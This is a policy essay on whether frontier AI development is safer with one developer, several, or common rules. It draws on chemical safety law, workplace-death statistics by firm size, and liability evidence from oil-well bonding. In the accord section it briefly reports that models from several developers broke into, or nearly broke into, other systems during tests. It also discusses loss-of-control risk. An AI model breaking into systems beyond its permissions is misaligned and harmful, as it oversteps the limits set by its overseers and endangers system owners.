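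The 2024 note calls the overall balance "very unclear", but its best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. The authors say they could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation can't restrain racing between Western companies, or if China can't speed up. They would also reconsider if someone designed reliable safeguards, or if a good single project proved easier to achieve than a good system of several. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

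Forethought doubts that centralisation is inevitable. If it were, the comparison would be pointless. If the market's revenue is more than double the cost of training, a second project can cover that cost with half the market. To stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, governments could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Without such measures, starting with several developers may not be enough to prevent centralisation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an admittedly speculative scenario where AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens next.

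The conclusion also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI altogether. The 2024 note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many of its writers' colleagues give, and it doesn't model the trade-off. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept all its claims about power and still prefer one project. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to develop more like earlier technologies, admit that promoting competition might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting competition cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

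## The case for common rules, whatever the number of developers

A third group thinks the risk depends on how dangerous a developer's work is and whether everyone who does that work has to stay within the same limits, rather than on the number of developers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds. He also argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

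Merging developers is an indirect way to make them this careful. If three developers rush because each fears the other two, a merger removes that fear, but it also removes rivals who might have caught a mistake and alternatives for customers. A limit that binds all three removes much of the fear and keeps the companies separate. In Gan's model, such a limit on research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%.

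Even if all developers merged into one, that developer would not account for the public's losses. Gan's common rule also leaves them out, because he sets it at the pace that would be best for the developers together. A legislature could correct this by setting a stricter limit than any group of developers would choose for itself.

### Regulating the hazard instead of the firm

US chemical safety law already works this way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers through its Process Safety Management standard of 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the surrounding public through its Risk Management Program of 1996. Each agency lists dangerous substances and sets a threshold quantity for each. OSHA's threshold is 100 pounds for phosgene, 1,500 for chlorine and 10,000 for anhydrous ammonia, which farms use as fertiliser and cold stores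 use as a refrigerant.

A site that has that much of a substance in one process at one time has a fixed set of duties. Its operator must work out what could go wrong and revisit the analysis at least every five years. It must also write operating procedures, train its workers, maintain its equipment, review changes before making them and audit its own compliance every three years. The operator also calculates how far a worst-case release would travel. The EPA requires much less if no homes, schools or other public places lie within that distance and no recent accident has harmed anyone off site.

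Both programmes have exceptions, but their main thresholds depend on how much of a chemical is at a site, not on staff or revenue. A company with a dozen workers that treats water with chlorine from two connected one-ton cylinders has 4,000 pounds, which is over both OSHA's threshold and the EPA's threshold of 2,500 pounds. A chemical company worth billions has neither set of duties for chlorine if it keeps 1,000 pounds at each of fifty separate sites, although it has 50,000 pounds in all. The thresholds limit how bad an unregulated accident at one site can be, but not how many such accidents there are.

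A rule based on a list of hazards also misses any hazard left off the list. In 2013 about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded at a small fertiliser distributor in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The EPA's programme covered the site because it stored ammonia, but the US Chemical Safety Board pointed out that neither the EPA nor OSHA had ammonium nitrate on its list. The Clean Air Act does impose a general duty on anyone handling extremely hazardous substances in any quantity, but that duty gives operators much less guidance than a list of specific tasks.

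For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a threshold based on what a model can do. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes such a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety levels.

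A threshold based on what a model can do could cover a start-up of forty people whose model can guide someone through making a pathogen, and exempt a huge company whose models only sort photographs. It could also cover a small firm that fine-tuned a public model on virology papers for a few thousand dollars. But capability is harder to measure than a quantity of chlorine, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and even then a test may miss something. Partly for this reason, some AI laws use compute thresholds instead.

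### Attempts at common restraint

Voluntary attempts to bind every developer have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was obviously because none could be confident that the others would pause.

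Three years later the head of a frontier developer called for a slowdown himself. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He wanted each frontier developer to give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, to check whether it kept its promises. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. His company, Anthropic, promised to let evaluators in even if its rivals did not. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

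The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed about two weeks later. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the accord, companies should monitor risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also make sure their models don't break into other systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done or come close to doing during tests. The accord's other three layers (the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee) check these controls, and the team and the committee must also see that the company fixes any problems.

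The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These precautions are sensible but fall well short of a common rule. Only six companies signed, one of them mainly a chip maker, and none of the smaller developers did. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to". The accord has no penalties for breaking it, and Basu reported that President Trump described it only as "morally binding".

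The signatories did not rule out making the four layers law, but Gan points out that even if Congress did so, each developer could still go as fast as it liked.

Audits without penalties may not achieve much either. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish banks severely. By November Amodei was proposing legislation that would cover risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also slow frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help.

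David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) responded by pointing out that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

### Agreement among many developers

A common rule is harder to agree on and enforce when there are more developers. If each one has to check on every other, there are three pairs to cover with three developers and 435 with thirty. A single developer that refuses to join may spoil a voluntary deal, because the rest will fear being overtaken. Gan notes that a developer can gain by cheating even when everyone else complies, since secretly speeding up improves its chance of winning.

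In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and each firm chooses how fast to develop. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

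Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because the firm can build a longer lead before its rival responds. This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators. But the model has only two firms, probably the easiest case for mutual restraint, so it gives little reason to expect that thirty firms would slow down on their own.

Supporters of common rules can answer part of this objection. A law doesn't need each developer's consent, and a single inspectorate would check thirty developers instead of 435 pairs. A hazard trigger would shrink the group further, because most firms that fine-tune models would fall below it. The few companies that make and package advanced chips could also help a government identify who can train a frontier model, however many developers there are, but they couldn't help it find someone who makes an existing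 model more dangerous with a handful of chips.

Common rules are harder to apply across national borders. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down such cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. An American rule that didn't bind Chinese developers would leave out much of frontier AI development, but a merger of American developers wouldn't bind them either.

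### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to hold back a product often do so to raise its price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, therefore bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in AI development in this category.

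Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineering association tried to justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company that lost could owe triple damages, so its lawyers might advise against relying on that defence.

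The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. The table summarises Felstead's analysis.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product |
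| Developers promise one another that they will pause | High, because a court could treat the promise as illegal per se |
| Congress requires developers to stop at set capability levels | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a voluntary pause hold, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. Only the statute avoids this problem, and Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

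Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed pact, but the suit still gives other executives a reason to keep quiet about slowing down. The regular meetings planned under the accord may also raise antitrust questions, although its commitments concern safety controls and not output.

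Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors more than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's waiver is much narrower. Permission to compare test results would give a cartel far less cover than permission to delay products together.

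Most antitrust experts seem to oppose a formal exemption but welcome guidance from regulators. Most of those who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question on this took that view in the business group's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on standards. Gan suggests that the authorities should distinguish safety standards and limits on research from agreements about prices or output.

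A statute would largely settle the antitrust question, but large developers could still lobby for duties that newcomers can't afford. A hazard trigger limits this danger, because developers of harmless models would have no duties. But the fixed costs of tests and audits would burden small frontier developers most. Some might give up or sell themselves to a larger one, so common rules could reduce the number of developers.

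## Accident rates in small and large workplaces

If common rules drive small developers out of the market, the effect on safety depends partly on how careful those developers were. AI is too young to have a long accident record, but governments have counted deaths and injuries at work for decades. Their figures provide a test of the claim that large organisations are safer because they can afford more safety staff and have more to lose. In the early 1980s, 59% of American workplaces with 500 or more workers employed a safety or hygiene specialist, compared with 2% of those with 8 to 99.

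### Separating the site from the firm

A large company might be safe because of its resources or because its employees work in large plants. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues separated these two explanations in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), a study for RAND. They began with 17,481 deaths that the safety agency OSHA investigated from 1992 to 2001. OSHA's files gave the number of workers at each site and in the whole firm. The researchers then calculated death rates using Census Bureau counts of the people employed in each combination of site size and firm size.

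The main comparison excludes construction because OSHA counts the people on a building site, while the Census Bureau counts those attached to an office. It covers the remaining 10,742 deaths. Few of these were from road crashes or assaults, which OSHA seldom investigates.

The smallest sites were the most dangerous. Outside retail, RAND found that sites with 1 to 19 workers had death rates 4 to 10 times those of the safest size category. In manufacturing, the annual rate was 8.1 deaths per 100,000 workers at these sites and 1.1 at sites with 1,000 or more workers.

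The effect of firm size was weaker and depended on the size of the site. The table shows annual deaths per 100,000 manufacturing workers, excluding logging, which is very dangerous and consists mostly of tiny firms.

| Workers in the whole firm | Sites with 1–19 workers | Sites with 20–49 workers | Sites with 100–249 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 | – |
| 50–99 | 25.3 | 6.0 | – |
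| 100–249 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 250–499 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 500–999 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

At sites with fewer than 20 workers, the smallest firms had the lowest death rate and mid-sized firms had by far the highest. At sites with 100 to 249 workers, the death rate fell as firms got larger.

Mid-sized firms also had the most dangerous small sites in transport, wholesale, retail, finance and services. But in wholesale, retail and finance, and in the total for all industries, firms with 1,000 or more workers had safer small sites than the smallest firms did. The total may partly reflect the fact that many of the very large firms' small sites are shops and bank branches.

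Manufacturing firms with fewer than 20 workers had a death rate of 7.1 (including logging), compared with 1.3 for firms with 1,000 or more. RAND attributes much of the difference to larger firms having larger sites, which a comparison of firms alone would not show.

### An owner on the premises

RAND had expected larger firms to be safer because they have a stronger financial incentive to prevent accidents. American employers buy insurance that compensates injured workers, and a large firm's premium rises if its workers have many accidents. A small firm has too few accidents for an insurer to judge it on its own record, so it pays roughly the industry average. The weak effect of firm size suggests that this incentive matters less than RAND thought, or that something offsets it.

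This counts somewhat against the argument that large AI developers are careful because they have more to lose. But RAND's top category starts at 1,000 workers, and a firm that size is usually too small to insure itself and pay for every injury directly. The category therefore includes many firms besides those with the strongest incentive to prevent injuries.

RAND explains the smallest firms' good record by noting that the owner may be on the premises, since most of these firms have only one site. Mendeloff suggested in RAND's press release that an owner might feel more responsible for workers than a hired manager would. Safety+Health's *Safety at small businesses* quotes the owner of a 60-person manufacturer, who knew all his workers and how many children they had. He said a serious injury to one would be like an injury in the family.

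The same article includes an interview with the only safety manager at an asphalt company with up to 130 workers. The company had 13 or 14 sites, and he could visit just one or two a day, so he had to rely on employees at the rest. A firm this size may have too many workers for its owner to watch and still not be large enough to have a safety specialist at each site.

RAND had no data on where owners worked and calls its explanation speculative. A Danish study described in Eurofound's *Link between quality of work environment and size of workplace* (2006) doesn't fit that explanation very well. The study looked separately at companies owned by their managers and companies owned by outsiders. Smaller manager-owned companies had worse conditions than larger ones on 10 of 19 physical and chemical measures and better conditions on none, while smaller outsider-owned companies mostly had better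 conditions than larger ones. If an owner's presence were enough to protect workers, you would expect the reverse. But the study measured working conditions, not deaths, and the two groups of companies may do different kinds of work.

Owners of small firms may also learn little from accidents. *Safety in numbers?* (Poland, 2017) cites research showing that they tend to see a serious accident as unavoidable or the worker's fault. Any other explanation might require them to take the blame themselves.

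### How firm the pattern is

RAND also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It used about 190,000 OSHA inspections in manufacturing from 1984 to 1995. Some inspections investigated deaths, and the rest were at sites OSHA picked more or less at random.

In both the regression and the table, small sites were more dangerous than large ones, and the smallest firms had the safest small sites. In the regression, the smallest firms also had the safest large sites, which contradicts the table. At sites with fewer than 20 workers, the largest firms' death rate was about six times that of the smallest firms in the regression, compared with about two and a half times in the table. Mid-sized firms had the highest rate by either method, but the peak was among firms with 50 to 99 workers in the table and 500 to 999 in the regression. Controlling for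 unions and for whether a site was in a metropolitan area hardly changed the results.

The very high rates for mid-sized firms come from small groups of workers. Manufacturing firms (including logging) with 20 to 49 workers employed only about 24,000 people at sites with fewer than 20 workers, and 80 of them died over the ten years. OSHA's inspectors recorded whatever size a company reported. If a firm with 25 workers at a single site reported only 15, OSHA would count a death there among sites with fewer than 20 workers, but the Census Bureau would not count the firm's workers in that group.

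A few such mistakes would be enough to inflate the rate. In construction, where the two agencies count sites differently, the same calculation gives an implausible 1,507 deaths per 100,000 workers for this combination of sizes. The ranking is more believable than the exact rates because it also appears in the regression, which avoids the mismatch by using only OSHA figures. There too, mid-sized firms' small sites are much more dangerous than those of the smallest firms.

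Another possibility is that small sites do more dangerous work. RAND points out that a steel mill with 50 workers probably does different work from one with 1,000. Comparing sites within narrower industries reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. In manufacturing as a whole, the smallest sites had about seven times the death rate of the largest. In eight of the nine industries RAND examined, such as shipyards and iron foundries, the smallest sites still had the highest death rate, typically about five times that of the largest.

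Some economists have argued that large firms spin off their risky units to avoid liability. If so, small firms would look careless merely because they had taken on the dangerous jobs. RAND found little sign of this over time, since death rates at small sites fell slightly relative to those at larger ones between the 1980s and 2001. But RAND couldn't tell from its data whether firms had chosen their size because of the risks.

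### Why injury counts mislead

Official injury counts show almost the opposite pattern. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational injuries and illnesses and establishment size* (2007), American workplaces with 1 to 10 workers reported 1.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2006, compared with 5.5 at workplaces with 50 to 249 workers.

Oleinick, Gluck and Guire (1995), in *Establishment size and risk of occupational injury*, looked for reasons why small workplaces in Michigan might really have fewer injuries. They found that small workplaces had more risk factors, including younger workers and more construction work. Injured workers at small sites also missed more time, as you would expect if many minor injuries went unreported. The researchers concluded that under-reporting was the likely explanation for the lower reported injury rates.

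California's records support them. The state requires employers to report deaths and most injuries that keep a worker in hospital for more than 24 hours. From 1992 to 2001, manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers had about 11% of the industry's workers, 18% of its reported hospitalisations and 32% of its reported deaths. Their share was larger for deaths, which are harder to hide than hospitalisations. *Analysis of Falls from Height Variables in Occupational Accidents* shows a similar pattern, with very small companies having 19% of all accidental falls but 31% of the fatal ones.

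RAND checked whether small sites have deadlier kinds of accident and found that electrocutions, which are unusually likely to kill, were somewhat more common there. But in a typical industry where small sites had 4 deaths per 100,000 workers, the extra electrocutions would explain only about 0.1 of those 4 deaths.

A careful workplace can look dangerous when others under-report their injuries. Morantz found that unionised American coal mines had 29% to 83% fewer deaths than other mines, but more reported injuries overall. Their workers were probably better at getting injuries recorded. AI developers that disclose more incidents could look worse for the same reason.

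Deaths are harder to hide, so RAND relied on them. Still, excluding road crashes and assaults, OSHA's files contained only about 77% as many manufacturing deaths as a fuller federal census. RAND considered whether the smallest firms looked safe because they had failed to report deaths. Underreporting could explain some of their advantage, but probably not most of it. If their true death rate were as high as that of mid-sized firms' small sites, they would have had to leave at least three-quarters of their deaths unreported.

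Death counts are an incomplete measure of safety too. *Safety regulation and firm size*, an analysis of a 1969 coal mine safety law, warns that counting only deaths may overstate the law's benefits, because non-fatal accidents increased after 1970. A workplace could also avoid deaths while exposing people to chemicals that harm them decades later.

### Other countries and industries

New Zealand's injury data provide a good check because the country's public accident scheme covers everyone, and a health professional files the claim when an injured person seeks treatment, so employers have less opportunity to hide injuries. The researcher Poland linked these claims to tax records for 2002 to 2015 and looked at injuries serious enough to lead to payments beyond medical fees. She found no clear relationship with firm size overall, and the pattern varied by industry. A later study by the New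 Zealand Work Research Institute also found that injury rates were not generally higher in smaller firms.

These results don't contradict RAND's, because they cover injuries in firms, while RAND's cover deaths at sites. But they make it harder to argue that small firms are dangerous everywhere. Earlier New Zealand studies had found that injury rates fell with firm size, but they had to estimate size from payroll.

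European studies conflict. Poland reports that Italian rates of fatal and permanently disabling injuries fell steadily as firms got larger. But a Danish study of hospital records by Pedersen, Hannerz and Christensen found more injuries among manual construction workers at firms with 20 or more employees than at smaller ones. Hospital records don't depend on employers to report injuries, and counting only manual workers keeps a large firm's office staff from lowering its injury rate. But the records also include injuries that happened outside work.

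In *Small Is Not Always Beautiful*, Sørensen, Hasle and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion about small firms from the Danish study that Eurofound describes. They argue that accident counts have encouraged a myth that small companies are safer. They instead used answers from a random sample of employees, and found that the smaller a privately owned company was, the worse its physical conditions tended to be.

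Equipment World reports that the death rate at US construction firms with fewer than 20 employees rose 57% between 2008 and 2016, while deaths at larger firms fell 30%. The small firms had 37% of the workers and 67% of the deaths, a death rate about three and a half times that at larger firms. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the way the agencies count. When RAND used firm size for both deaths and employment in its construction data, the death rate was about the same for small and mid-sized firms and fell sharply only at those with 1,000 or more workers.

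Coal mining is an exception to the usual pattern, in which smaller sites are more dangerous. *Safety vs. productivity and other factors in US underground coal mines* (Grayson, 2002) found that larger mines generally had more severe injury records in 1996. That was only one year, but a large site can have hazards that a small one lacks. Trucking fits the usual pattern. RAND found a death rate about 14 times as high at the smallest sites as at the largest, although its figures leave out highway crashes.

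### New firms and firms short of money

Small firms are often new, so inexperience might explain some of their accidents. *Is Occupational Injury Risk Higher at New Firms?* (Seabury, Mendeloff and Neuhauser, 2014) examined insurance claims from single-site firms in Pennsylvania between 2001 and 2005. New firms at first appeared no more dangerous than old ones, and perhaps slightly safer.

The three researchers then looked only at firms that had reported at least one injury in 2000, which showed that these firms reported injuries at least sometimes. Among them, injury rates fell as firms got older. This suggests that new firms do have more injuries but fail to report many of them. It isn't conclusive, because this restriction may also have picked out unusually dangerous young firms.

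A firm's age may have only a small effect on its injury rate. Seabury and colleagues cite a study of Ontario firms by Tompa and Fang, which found that reported injury rates were 13% higher in a firm's first two years. That is far smaller than the differences between small and large sites. Some of the increase may come from new workers, who are also common in old firms that are growing fast. The New Zealand Work Research Institute found that injury claims became less frequent the longer people had been in their jobs.

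Lack of money is another possible cause. Training and maintenance cost money now and prevent accidents later, so a firm that is short of cash may cut them. Economists have found tentative evidence that companies' debts affect their workers' safety. But a shortage of money doesn't easily explain RAND's results. Small firms usually pay more to borrow, so if money were the main problem, the smallest firms should have had the most dangerous small sites. RAND didn't have the firms' accounts, so it couldn't test whether the mid-sized ones were under more financial strain.

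### From workplaces to AI developers

For AI developers, the size of the whole company may be the wrong thing to measure. A developer with 5,000 employees might leave a dangerous experiment to a team of twelve who rarely see a security specialist, and that team might be no safer than a twelve-person start-up. But AI teams can share testing tools and security systems more easily than factories can share a safety officer, so being small may be less of a handicap for them.

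A fast-growing, mid-sized developer may be the most worrying case. Its founders can no longer follow every experiment, and its few safety staff have to cover many projects. RAND's results make this plausible but don't prove it, because RAND compared firms of different sizes rather than following individual firms as they grew.

The smallest firms' good safety record is harder to apply to AI. If these firms are safer because owners know their workers, small AI developers may be no safer for strangers. Workers can also complain, quit or refuse a dangerous task, and their employer's insurance pays if they get hurt. Most people whom an AI model could harm have no such connection with its developer.

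The scale of the harm also differs. A faulty machine in a workshop with fifteen workers can kill only a few people, but an AI developer with fifteen staff could publish a model that millions use. Deaths per worker, a sensible measure for the workshop, is therefore a poor measure of the danger from such a developer.

Rare disasters also give managers little chance to learn. RAND notes that a typical workplace with 20 employees would have a death less than once a century. OSHwiki, a workplace safety reference site run by an EU agency, says that small enterprises generally don't look for risks systematically, which matters most for hazards that are hard to see, such as chemical exposure. The founder of an AI company can't spot a dangerous ability in a model just by being in the office, the way a workshop owner might notice a missing guard on a machine.

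## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A founder who notices a dangerous ability in a model still has to decide how much to spend on containing it. The decision depends partly on how much the company could lose, which for a judgment-proof firm is less than the harm it could cause.

### Ignoring most of the harm

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion), but the firm's own expected loss is only $100,000 (1% of $10 million). A safety measure that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of an accident would prevent $5 million of expected harm. It would save the firm just $50,000, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for it.

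Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes may take too little care, and may also enter a dangerous business that it should have stayed out of. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it would bear so few of those losses.

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. In the example above, strict liability would make the $1 million measure worth buying only for a firm with more than $200 million in assets. If a negligence rule required the measure, that threshold would fall to $100 million, and the firm with $10 million would still skip it.

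Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost about $10 million a year even if the insurer made no profit, and 99% of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would not bear if it were uninsured.

### The Texas bond requirement

Oil and gas wells are a good test of this theory because they can do damage long after they stop making money. Their operators are supposed to plug them to keep oil, gas and salty water from leaking. An operator that runs out of money may walk away instead, leaving an "orphan" well. A 2001 Texas law extended the state's partial bond requirement to all operators. A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that money will be available if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that insurers set premiums based on each driller's finances and safety record.

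Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the fact that the Texas rule reached operators at different times over a year. Each operator renews its licence annually in a month the state assigns, and the rule applied from its first renewal after the start of March 2002. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of operators with and without the obligation in the same month, when they faced the same oil prices. For departures and environmental damage, he compared the years before and after the change and used Louisiana as a check.

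Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that many of the operators were tiny. The smallest fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000, while the largest fifth had more than about $1 million. The appendix also gives a rough estimate that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average, mostly by putting groundwater at risk. One such well could therefore do more damage than a very small operator could pay for with several years' revenue.

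The table shows the percentage of operators that left the industry each year, counting from March to February.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (bond introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Many of the smallest operators left, while the largest were hardly affected. Louisiana had no comparable jump in exits, so a change in the national oil market probably doesn't explain them.

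The operators that left also abandoned fewer wells. They orphaned about 0.08 wells per lease (the right to drill on a piece of land) before the requirement and about 0.025 afterwards. Nearly all the improvement came from smaller operators. In the three years on either side of the change, the rate fell from 0.089 to 0.029 among the smallest four-fifths of operators. Among the largest fifth, it fell from 0.017 to 0.010, which could easily be chance.

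Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging fell by about a third per lease among the smallest four-fifths of operators. The American Economic Association reports no meaningful change among large ones.

Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana for comparison. These figures cover the whole state and don't separate small operators from large ones, because half of the blowout records had no permit number to link them reliably to an operator. Boomhower also measured the fall from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, but nobody needed a bond under it until nine months later. Some operators may have prepared early, but the blowout figures are still weaker evidence than those on orphan wells.

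Part of the improvement came about because the small drillers with the worst environmental records left, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. In the year the requirement took effect, the smallest 60% of operators gave up 12.8% of their high-quality leases, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Small operators had apparently been able to hold good sites partly because they didn't expect to pay for the damage. A market can therefore have many small firms because the law lets them leave others to pay for the harm they cause, rather than because they are better at the work.

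RAND's study of workplace deaths found little support for the idea that larger firms are safer because they have more to lose. The evidence from Texas supports it much more strongly. One possible reason for the difference is that American employers generally have to insure their workers, so even a small firm has cover for injuries to them. Before 2002, many Texas operators had no equivalent cover for damage to their neighbours' water.

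The requirement didn't solve the problem permanently. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the state had nearly 8,900 orphan wells. One likely reason is that the bonds are too small. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2482* proposed raising the bond from $2 to $3 per foot of well depth. At $2, a 5,000-foot well needs a bond of $10,000, but plugging a well can easily cost $50,000.

### Selling a well before the bill arrives

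Large firms can also avoid paying to clean up wells by selling them to firms that are unlikely to pay either. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studied hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, excluding large mergers and internal reorganisations. Wells with little expected revenue left were more likely to change hands, and they tended to go to smaller firms.

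Suppose that plugging a well will cost $100,000. A large company expects to pay all of it. A small company thinks there is a 60% chance that it will have gone out of business by then, so its expected cost is only $40,000. The well is therefore worth $60,000 more to the small company, even if it's no better at producing oil. Both companies can gain from a sale by splitting that $60,000 through the price, but the public is left with an expected bill of $60,000.

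Another, more innocent explanation is that small firms may have lower running costs, which would let them keep an old well profitable. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of the study, gives some support to both explanations. Wells that went to small firms were more likely to remain in production, although they produced less. But among wells that had stopped producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

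The gap was wider for wells that small firms had bought from large firms than for wells they had kept all along. Compared with a well that stayed with a large firm, a well that stayed with a small firm was about 4 percentage points less likely to be plugged, and one that a large firm sold to a small firm was about 9 percentage points less likely.

A small firm's bad record is therefore partly due to the large company that sold it the wells. If a regulator counts unplugged wells by their current owner, the large company's record looks clean because it sold its liabilities. The same could be true in other industries where companies can sell or contract out their most dangerous work.

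In an interview on Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage said that the analysis didn't perfectly isolate the effect of a sale. The economists controlled for factors including each well's age, depth and past production, but large firms may still have sold wells that were harder to plug in ways the data didn't show.

She described a reform, which several states are exploring, that would require a higher bond before a sale could go ahead. This could stop sales that are only meant to avoid liability while allowing those that make production cheaper. Another remedy is to hold the seller responsible. Opportune (2023), a consultancy, reports that federal rules for offshore wells have always kept former owners liable for plugging costs. This gives a large company that sells its wells a reason to care whether the buyer can pay.

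### Liability that stops at the subsidiary

Instead of finding a buyer, a company can put dangerous work in a subsidiary, which is legally a separate company. If something goes wrong, the parent company usually loses no more than the subsidiary is worth.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened this protection. Some regional appeals courts had held parent companies responsible for toxic waste from any subsidiary they could control. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility directly. This changed the law in those regions but not in others, where courts already used a narrow test. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants that had the same parent company but were affected differently by the ruling.

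Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions increased their toxic ground pollution by 5–9% relative to plants elsewhere. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as the theory predicts.

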